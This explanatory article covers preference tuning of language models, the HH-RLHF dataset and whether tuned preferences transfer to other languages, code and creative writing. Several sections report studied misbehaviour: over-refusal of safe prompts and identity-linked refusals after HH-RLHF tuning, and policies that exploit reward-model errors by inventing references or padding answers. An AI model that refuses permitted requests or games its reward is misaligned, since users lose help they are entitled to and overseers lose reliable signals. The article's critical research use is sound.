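# Do preference-tuned language models generalise beyond English conversation? Evidence from other languages, code and creative writing

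## What is preference tuning, and how is it usually tested?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. It comes late in a chatbot's development. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it good at continuing a document but poor at answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off just before naming the US president of 2006. An untuned version of Meta's Llama model adds George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, a gambling law and the calendar. A model that has had the later training gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

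That later training has several parts. Instruction tuning uses worked examples to teach the model the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic. Preference tuning is used for tone, tact and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

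### From one human choice to a tuned model

Lambert illustrates style with the example of someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer answer acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and a night's rest. If a labeller prefers the warmer answer, the prompt and its two answers become a preference pair, in which the warm answer is "chosen" and the blunt one "rejected". Some labellers also record how strongly they prefer one answer, but most developers discard this and keep only which answer was preferred.

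Many such pairs train a reward model, which scores answers. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives the chosen answer the score $r_c$ and the rejected answer the score $r_r$, the predicted probability that a person picks the chosen one is

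$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the training loss for the pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$. Say the warm answer scores 1 and the blunt one 0. The predicted probability is then 0.73 and the loss 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training shifts the model's weights more strongly to correct the order.

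The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, and that amount can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for an answer in English and 2 for an answer in Swahili does not mean that the English answer is better, because the training never compared them.

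The next step changes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (often PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

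The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities $\pi$ have drifted from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is used partly because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and a policy that drifts far will produce other text. The penalty would be useful even with a flawless reward model, because a policy that maximises reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

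With the penalty in place, the ideal tuned policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would write that answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score. The exponential turns the score into a multiplier on that probability. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The smaller it is, the more a given difference in score affects the probabilities. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to one. Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the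 evidence.

Suppose that only our two answers are possible, that the starting model writes the blunt one 80% of the time, and that the warm one scores higher by 1. Tuning with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the blunt one by about 7.4, and its share rises from 20% to 65%. With $\beta = 0.1$, its share exceeds 99.9%. With $\beta = 1$, it reaches only 40%, so the tuned policy still writes the blunt answer more often, even though the labeller rejected it. The formula reweights answers the starting model could already write, so one that was very improbable at the start stays improbable unless its score is very high.

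It is less certain how much protection the penalty offers in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a simulation in which a "gold" reward model replaced human labellers, so that true quality could be measured. At a given amount of drift, the penalty raised the policy's score from the trained reward model but did not measurably improve its gold score.

### DPO and best-of-n

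Reinforcement learning on a large model is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids it by turning the formula round. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the starting model:

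$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. Training can now run directly on the preference pairs. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to write fresh answers along the way.

There is now some dispute over whether DPO reaches the same target. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the starting model does not favour the rejected answers too strongly. The example with $\beta = 1$ does not meet this condition. DPO's loss falls as the probability of the warm answer rises from 20% to 40%, although the blunt answer remains more likely. Penalised reinforcement learning has the same ideal outcome there.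 Yang and colleagues accept that outcome as a proper compromise between reward and drift for reinforcement learning, but count it as a failure for DPO. Empirical results probably matter more to practitioners. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Rafailov and colleagues used n = 128 as a rough stand-in for well-run reinforcement learning. Producing 128 answers to every question takes too much computation for most products, but the method is useful in research because it shows what a reward model can do without the complications of a training run.

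### Testing the reward model

One of the two usual tests takes less compute because it involves no tuning. Researchers hold back some preference pairs and count how often the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard example, RewardBench, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It consists of 2,985 English prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher, and guessing yields 50%.

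The pairs cover chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. Each code pair contains a correct program and a buggy one, with 164 pairs in each of six programming languages. The safety pairs include 250 prompts that only sound dangerous, where the chosen answer helps and the rejected one refuses. Each pair is meant to have a checkable reason for the preference. Older test sets lack such reasons, and accuracy on them peaks at 60 to 70% because the human labellers disagree with one another.

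RewardBench also accommodates reward models that work in quite different ways, which Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, sort into three kinds:

- Classifiers are the models described above, trained on pairs to output a score.
- Generative reward models are ordinary chat models that receive both answers, write out a comparison and finish with a verdict. A widely used prompt tells them to ignore the order and length of the answers.
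- Implicit reward models come free with DPO. Since the method ties reward to probability, one can score an answer by how much likelier the tuned policy is to write it than the starting model was.

Different kinds of reward model can perform alike on one set of pairs and very differently on another. Tülu 2 70B, a DPO-tuned model, scored 97.5% on RewardBench's chat pairs, slightly above the 96.9% of ArmoRM, the classifier that then led the ranking. On the older preference test sets, ArmoRM scored 74.3% and Tülu 2 scored 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

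A more basic worry is that an accurate reward model may not lead to a good policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) treat the quality of the resulting policy as the real test of a reward model. Researchers measure accuracy instead because training a policy with every candidate costs too much. Among top reward models, Frick and colleagues found that higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after tuning.

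*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was designed so that benchmark accuracy would better predict how useful a reward model is in practice. In most test items, the reward model must find one correct answer among four, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%, and most prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. Across 113 reward models, the new score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 selection. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. In runs with 17 reward models, those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, provided that they came from the same base model as the policy and were trained on the same kind of prompts. Some of the highest scorers, built from a different base model, often failed to improve the policy at all.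 High accuracy is thus fair evidence that a reward model will work well for best-of-n selection, but only a rough way to screen reward models for reinforcement learning, even when the language and task stay the same.

### Testing the tuned policy

In the other usual test, a judge compares the tuned policy's answer to each prompt with a rival answer and says which is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer, so a policy with a 50% win rate is no better than its rival. The rival answer may come from the starting model, from a model trained with another method, or from the chosen answers in the dataset, so a 60% win rate can mean quite different things in different papers. The judge used to be a person but is now very often another language model, called a judge model.

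Many later papers use tests similar to those of Rafailov and colleagues. For dialogue, they tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of English conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared its answers with the chosen answers in the test data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to beat those answers more often than not, and it performed about as well as best-of-128 or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, and PPO won 57%.

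They also compared GPT-4's judgements with those of human raters. The human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked which summary was better and more concise. When the prompt left out conciseness, GPT-4 leaned towards longer, more repetitive text and DPO's share dropped to 47%, so the wording of the prompt changed which method won. On individual pairs, GPT-4 with the conciseness prompt agreed with the human raters 67% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, found agreement of roughly 60 to 70% between judge models and people in English and Spanish. This level of agreement is good enough for an average over many prompts, if the errors do not all lean the same way. These results do not show how well judge models agree with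 people in languages where nobody has made the comparison.

In the DPO paper's one test outside the training data, Rafailov and colleagues used policies tuned on Reddit posts to summarise news articles. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. DPO still had the higher win rate, but both methods now lost far more often than they won. The reference summaries were different too, so the size of the drop means little. The new task was also close to the old one, since both involved summarising English text.

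Lambert judges that RLHF generalises across domains far better than instruction tuning does, which gives some reason to hope that preference tuning also helps on tasks far from its training data. But developers train and test reward models mostly in English, as Gureja and colleagues observe, so the usual results seldom test this. A new method that beats its rivals on English conversations may not beat them when the user asks a question in Swahili or wants a Python function or a short story. The tuned model may not even be better at these tasks than the model it started from.

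## What does a result on HH-RLHF show?

Rafailov and colleagues tuned and tested DPO for dialogue on HH-RLHF, a dataset from an Anthropic project to train an assistant on human choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected it. Their goal was to find out whether their training techniques worked, "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean, so they mostly let the labellers interpret the two words as they saw fit.

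### How Anthropic collected the data

Most of the labellers were US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Early in the project, roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was the most sophisticated and varied. The researchers did not check whether the workers' choices agreed with anyone else's, because they guessed that people who wrote interesting dialogues would also be good judges of answers. Their demographic table lists 28 of these "select" workers, of whom 23 were aged 25 to 44 and none was over 54. They also tried workers from other countries, but spot checks suggested that the work was of lower quality.

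A worker typed a message to a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and picked one of two possible replies. The conversation continued from that reply, and typically produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply, so the other reply counts as the chosen one in the preference pair. Workers were told not to reward lying but weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

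Picking the worse reply let workers explore how badly the model could behave, but it also made the conversations increasingly harmful. The data therefore contain few examples of a model handling a bad request well, for instance by explaining what is wrong with it. A curt refusal is enough to score well on such data. Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly blamed the collection procedure and advised others to have workers pick the better reply.

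The data came in three batches:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if sample dialogues preceded each prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model with best-of-n selection (usually n = 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF-tuned models, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

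HH-RLHF contains 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. Nearly all the red-teaming replies come from the first batch, generated before any preference tuning, so they are a weak baseline for a policy to beat.

### The public subsets

The public release has about 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs, according to *Pref-CTRL* (2026), but a paper that reports results on HH-RLHF may have used only some of them. One common choice is the "static" data, meaning the base and rejection-sampling batches, on which Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments. Other papers use only the helpful pairs, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) does for its main training and evaluation. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) drops long items and keeps 34,873 helpful and 35,908 harmless training pairs. Harmlessness pairs make up about half of that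 mixture, compared with about a quarter of the full dataset.

The choice of subset matters because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. When a user asks how to rob a bank, the more helpful reply is also the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A tuned model could therefore do well on the helpful pairs without refusing anything, or on the harmless pairs by refusing everything. A paper that uses only one subset has not tested whether the model can tell when to help and when to refuse.

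### How noisy are the labels?

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 test pairs. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The sample may have been unusually hard, since reward models scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

Agreement this low puts a ceiling on the accuracy that a reward model can reach. Suppose that every pair has one right label, that a researcher and a crowdworker each find it with the same probability $q$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

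$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives $q \approx 0.755$. A perfect reward model, one that always finds the right label, would then match the crowdworkers' labels only about 75% of the time. On the remaining pairs it would count as wrong because the crowdworker was.

The figure is rough, and the assumptions behind it are generous in some ways:

- With only 320 pairs, sampling error alone puts the true agreement anywhere from about 58% to 68%, and the ceiling from about 70% to 80%.
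- The researchers may have been more reliable than the crowdworkers. If they were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time and the ceiling is 63%. If the researchers were right only 70% of the time, the ceiling rises to about 82%.
- Some pairs are harder than others. Say that everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Agreement is again 63%, but now the ceiling is 63% too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data do typically cluster in this way, on complex or ambiguous prompts.
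- Mistakes may not be independent. If crowdworkers share a habit, such as favouring confident replies, a reward model can learn the habit and beat the ceiling without being any better at finding the right label.

Some pairs may also have no right label. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered survey questions without holding any opinion, or made one up on the spot. When they removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently from two preference datasets, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If many crowdworkers had no real preference between two replies, a better reward model has no preference to learn from those pairs.

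Reward models come fairly close to the ceiling. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) used one that ranks 69% of held-out pairs correctly. A gap of one or two points between two good reward models on this test may reflect how well each predicts the crowdworkers' habits.

Direct estimates of the share of bad labels vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts it at 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels, then reversing the 25% that still conflicted with the model's predictions. DPO worked better on the altered labels than on the originals, which suggests that the reversals fixed more mistakes than they introduced. But some of the gain could come from consistency, since labels already adjusted to fit one model are easier for another to learn.

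*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports a narrower search, for records whose labels contradict those of similar records. It found 3,873 flawed records, about 2.4% of the training data. This probably underestimates the noise, because the search would miss a wrong label on a record with no close neighbour. The DPO loss for any pair starts at about 0.69, when the policy and the starting model are identical. During training, the loss fell steadily on clean records but rose to 0.955 on the contradictory ones, even though they were in the training data, so the policy had learned to prefer the answer that the label rejects.

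### An audit of the contents

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) is the most thorough outside examination of the dataset. Its topic analysis found that conversations in the helpful part are about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, with "oregano" and "squash" among the characteristic words. Conversations in the harmless part cover digital piracy, relationships and alcohol, and contain many slurs and crime-related words. The only topic the two parts share is small talk between worker and model.

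The red-teaming prompts fall into ten groups, including theft, racist language, privacy, drugs and harmful pranks. One group contains prompts that would not provoke harm from any model. One worker asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crime. The dataset does not record how severe each prompt is, so each pair counts equally in training and testing.

Chehbouni and colleagues then read 4,200 of the answers that the dataset marks as the more harmless of two, a random tenth of the total, and sorted them by what the model had actually done:

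- 11.8% were acceptable. The model declined for reasons of safety, or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand it or asked for more information.
- 43.7% were harmful. The model did what the red-teamer wanted or expressed a harmful opinion, and the rejected answer was worse.

The auditors sorted the conversations themselves, with only one person reading each, so the exact shares are uncertain. A label only records which of two answers is less harmful, so the figures don't mean that 88% of the labels are wrong, and a reward model can still learn something from two bad answers ranked correctly. But many training recipes also use the chosen answers directly. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe for DPO first trains the model to imitate them, even though many are answers nobody would want it to give. A win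 rate measured against the chosen answers in the test data is also less informative, because nonsensical answers are easy to beat.

To see what models learn from this material, Chehbouni and colleagues applied the same procedure to three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful part of the dataset, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then counted the models' refusals on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

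| Starting model | Preference data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
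| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The full dataset taught all three models to refuse unsafe requests more often than safe ones, but it also caused much over-refusal, where models refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Part of the improvement on unsafe prompts comes from how refusals were counted. The count relies on key phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the tuned models often apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, against 0.1% for the helpful-only version. The models seem to have learned confused answers from the dataset as well as principled refusals.

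Refusals also depended on which group a question mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues took XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination and inserted each identity term in turn. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". This broadly matches the training data, where "young" and "old" appear more in the helpful part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" more in the harmless part. It suggests that a model can learn from HH-RLHF to treat some groups as a dangerous subject.

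The results from the filtered dataset only partly support this explanation. Refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the identity terms, but on XSTest as a whole, refusals of unsafe prompts fell too. For GPT-2, the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts was 27.5 points with the full data and 26 points with the filtered data. Filtering made that model refuse less often in general, but did not make it better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

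### Trustworthiness in English

If preferences for helpful and harmless answers do not carry over to closely related qualities in English, it is harder to assume that they carry over to Swahili or Python. Li and colleagues tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B, none larger than about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 100,000 static pairs. They trained each model on the chosen answers, applied either PPO or DPO, and ran five tests of trustworthiness before and after:

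- Machine ethics improved. Given 983 descriptions of morally wrong acts, the untuned models failed to recognise 56.8% as wrong. PPO brought this down to 38.3% and DPO to 40.3%.
- Stereotyping became much worse. The models had agreed with fewer than 40% of 1,152 prejudiced statements about demographic groups, and after tuning they agreed with more than 80%.
- Truthfulness declined. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by a quarter on average.
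- Privacy declined slightly. A user told the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. The models gave it away 12% more often than before.
- Toxicity hardly changed. Training on the chosen answers raised it a little and the later step lowered it again. Among the chosen answers themselves, 5.7% were highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones.

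The one improvement, on the ethics test, may only reflect a greater tendency to say yes. Every item in that test describes a wrong act, so a model that answers yes whenever it is asked "Is this against human morality?" gets a perfect score. In the stereotyping test, a model that always says yes gets the worst possible score. Tuning that merely made the models say yes more often would therefore produce both results. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data make models more inclined to agree with users, and they offer a similar explanation for the privacy result. An ethics test that included some innocent acts would distinguish a better grasp of ethics from a tendency to say yes.

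They also expect larger models to behave in the same way, because earlier work found larger models no more trustworthy in these respects. There is evidence against this, at least for truthfulness. Bai and colleagues also trained on the static data, and their large models improved on TruthfulQA, with bigger gains for bigger models. Their small models got worse on a wide range of other tests, and they warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. The same warning applies to the audit, whose largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. So a result on HH-RLHF may not hold for models of a different size, even when the language and the test stay the same.

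### Why researchers still use it

HH-RLHF is useful because it is large, anyone can download it, and people rather than language models made the choices. Bai and colleagues argued that companies should share such data openly, as few did, because outsiders cannot otherwise check claims about safety. When two research groups train on the same pairs, a difference in their results is also more likely to come from their methods. Reward models seem to learn something general from the dataset. Those trained by Bai and colleagues scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which people average 75%. Bai and colleagues also took models already trained to write code and tuned them on conversations, with encouraging results.

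Bai and colleagues also never presented the data as a test of other languages or cultures. They did not expect their reward models to agree with people about dialogues quite different from the crowdworkers' own. When they asked a tuned model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it described US law and American opinion, which they attributed to training in English by US-based crowdworkers. Much of the criticism above is about how others have used the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite it and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most treated the data mainly as a benchmark for methods of optimising on human preferences, or cited the work as background. Half mentioned the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which researchers tend to treat as an unavoidable consequence of safety, although Bai and colleagues had traced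 part of it to their own data collection.

HH-RLHF may be becoming too easy to be a useful benchmark for comparing methods. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from large base models, with a reward model as the judge. The paper's own method won 96 to 97% of comparisons with the reference answers in HH-RLHF, which leaves later methods almost no room to improve. It also came first on most of the other English benchmarks in the paper, so its very large lead on HH-RLHF was matched by good results elsewhere. Smaller gains carried over less reliably, even to other questions in English. Aligner, a model that rewrites another model's answers, raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B on HH-RLHF from 60% to 89%, but scores on two general tests of answer quality barely changed, going from 5.25 to 5.31 on MT-Bench and from 3.5 to 3.1 on ArenaHard.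 The pattern was the same with the other two base models.

Papers from 2026 still rely on HH-RLHF, some more cautiously than others. *Pref-CTRL* also uses three other preference datasets, but it evaluates on a random 1,000 of the HH-RLHF test pairs, which gives a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about three points either way. *TPMM-DPO* adds 1,000 examples from another dataset, UltraFeedback, to check generalisation across domains. That is more than many papers do, but UltraFeedback's prompts come from general chat collections, so the two domains are similar. Neither paper mentions that HH-RLHF is in English when describing it, and nor does *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, which calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research. Researchers who want human-labelled data beyond English conversation can now use *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025),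 an open dataset with separate subsets for code and for other languages.

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and describes HH-RLHF as representative of varied real-world instructions, including coding and creative writing. This has some basis, since crowdworkers could ask for anything, and Bai and colleagues suggested having the model rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper or write a text one paragraph at a time. But the dataset may contain too few such requests to test these skills, and the topics that stood out in the audit were cooking, history and holidays. The experiment in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* used 600 pairs and cut the text off at 300 characters, or about fifty words, which leaves little room for a program or a story.

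## Why might preferences learned in one setting fail in another?

Suppose a model tuned on HH-RLHF writes poor answers in Swahili. Its reward model may score Swahili text inaccurately, or Swahili speakers may prefer different kinds of answers than the HH-RLHF annotators did. The model may not know enough Swahili to write good answers, or the tuning may have exploited mistakes in the reward model. Each problem needs a different remedy, but an ordinary win rate would be low in all four cases.

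### Four causes of failure

The inputs can change while the standard of quality stays the same. A good English answer is still good when translated well into Spanish, but a reward model trained on English may no longer score it highly. This can happen even when the labels are correct. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many different scoring rules can fit the same human choices, even with unlimited data. Two rules that agree on all the English pairs may disagree on the Spanish ones. If this is the problem, Spanish speakers should make the same choices as the English-speaking labellers, but the reward model should make more mistakes in Spanish than in English. Training on translated preference pairs should then help.

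The standard for a good answer can also change. A reply that sounds friendly in one language may be too familiar in another. A program has to run, however pleasant the explanation, and a well-written story may still be poor if it resembles every other story. In these cases, people in the new setting would reverse some of the original choices, so translated pairs would teach the model the wrong preferences and developers would need new judgements. Standards differ even within English. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares several datasets and finds that most personality traits are about equally popular in each. But in "arena" data, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, voters did not seem to prefer politeness as raters elsewhere did, and they hardly favoured less harmful answers.

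Sometimes the model lacks the ability to answer well in the new setting, and preference tuning only reweights answers that it could already write. If only one in a thousand of its Hausa answers is correct, a batch of 16 contains a correct one about 1.6% of the time, and a batch of 128 about 12% of the time. Best-of-n selection would usually fail even with a perfect reward model. More Hausa text might help such a model, but more preference pairs would make little difference.

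Finally, optimisation can exploit the reward model's errors. For example, a reward model might score confident-sounding references slightly too highly. Its accuracy would look fine on an ordinary test set, where few answers contain invented references, but a policy rewarded for them would invent more and more. The sign of this problem is that answers get worse as tuning continues while the reward model's scores keep rising. The usual remedy, as Casper and colleagues note, is to collect fresh labels on the policy's latest answers.

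### How a shortcut can pass the test

Imagine a reward model that always picks the longer answer. In one set of pairs the longer answer is better 70% of the time, so the model scores 70%, about as well as good reward models do on HH-RLHF. In another setting, people prefer the shorter answer in 60% of pairs, and the same model scores 40%. Now compare it with a second model that finds the better answer 70% of the time regardless of length:

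| Reward model | Longer answer better in 70% of pairs | Shorter answer better in 60% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 70% | 40% |
| Right 70% of the time at any length | 70% | 70% |

Researchers can't infer the second accuracy figure from the first alone. If they suspected that a model was relying on length, they could split the first set of pairs by whether the longer answer was better or worse. The shortcut model would get every pair right in the first group and every pair wrong in the second, while the other model would score 70% on both. But this test works only if someone thinks to check length, and there are many other possible shortcuts.

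Real preference datasets reward many features that may not suit other settings. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) predicted people's choices from 50 plainly worded features. In SHP, a set of choices between Reddit comments, "is longer and more detailed" was among the strongest predictors. In HH-RLHF, the strongest positive predictors were "includes educational content" and "is structured with clear, distinct sections". These features can make an answer better, but a reward model that relied on them would do badly with poems. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups answers by topic and measures whether the labels in each group favour a given trait, which can help find such problems. A preference for headings is probably sensible if it appears only in long explanations, but it may be a shortcut if it appears everywhere.

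The length example could fit more than one of the four causes. If people in both settings wanted the most useful answer, and longer answers happened to be more useful in the first setting, then only the inputs changed. If people in the second setting value brevity more, the standard changed. A policy tuned against this reward model would learn to pad its answers even in the first setting, which is a case of exploited errors.

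### Reasons to expect transfer

Preferences learned in one setting may carry over to another if the language model uses the same internal representations in both. For example, if it represents rudeness in much the same way in English and Spanish, training against rudeness in English should reduce it in Spanish too. Studies of training models to be less toxic give some support to this.

A reward model starts with the representations of the language model it is built from, but it may not keep all the useful information in them. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze various reward models and trained small classifiers to read six qualities from their internal states. With UltraRM-13B, the classifier detected helpfulness with 74.5% accuracy but harmlessness with only 54.5%, little better than guessing between two labels. With Llama 2 13B Chat, which is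 not a reward model, accuracy on harmlessness was 78.1%. The chat model had been through its own preference tuning, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to UltraRM's training.

Preferences learned in English conversation may still transfer, because many of the habits people reward there are useful almost everywhere. A model that has learned to answer the question, cover each part of it and stop when finished should also respond better to requests in Swahili or requests for Python code. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes how well RLHF models generalise to new prompts as impressive, but new prompts can still be ordinary English ones.

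Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the gap between a policy's performance on its training data and on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the key features. A large set of English conversations may not cover the key features of code or Swahili, and adding more English conversations would not fix this.

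### RLHF compared with supervised tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped models cope with unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, they compared supervised models, which were trained on worked examples, with models further trained with RLHF. They also tested best-of-16 selection on the supervised models. The main models were all versions of LLaMA 7B, and GPT-4 judged their answers against reference answers.

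For summarisation, the models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on new Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they were tested on new instructions of the kind used in training, a mixed set called AlpacaEval, and a harder set of requests with several steps, such as one for a summary of the Cold War, its outcome and its significance today.

RLHF beat supervised tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but this does not by itself show that it generalises better, because a model can lead on both and still lose just as much performance when the inputs change. On news articles and AlpacaEval, performance measured against the reference answers fell by about the same amount for both kinds of model. In head-to-head comparisons, RLHF's win rate over the supervised model was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. RLHF held up much better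 only on the multi-step requests. The claim that it generalises better when the change is large therefore depends heavily on that one test set, which was also in English.

A small check with human raters also casts doubt on GPT-4's ratings. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. Twenty-five articles are too few to show whether GPT-4 or the raters were more accurate.

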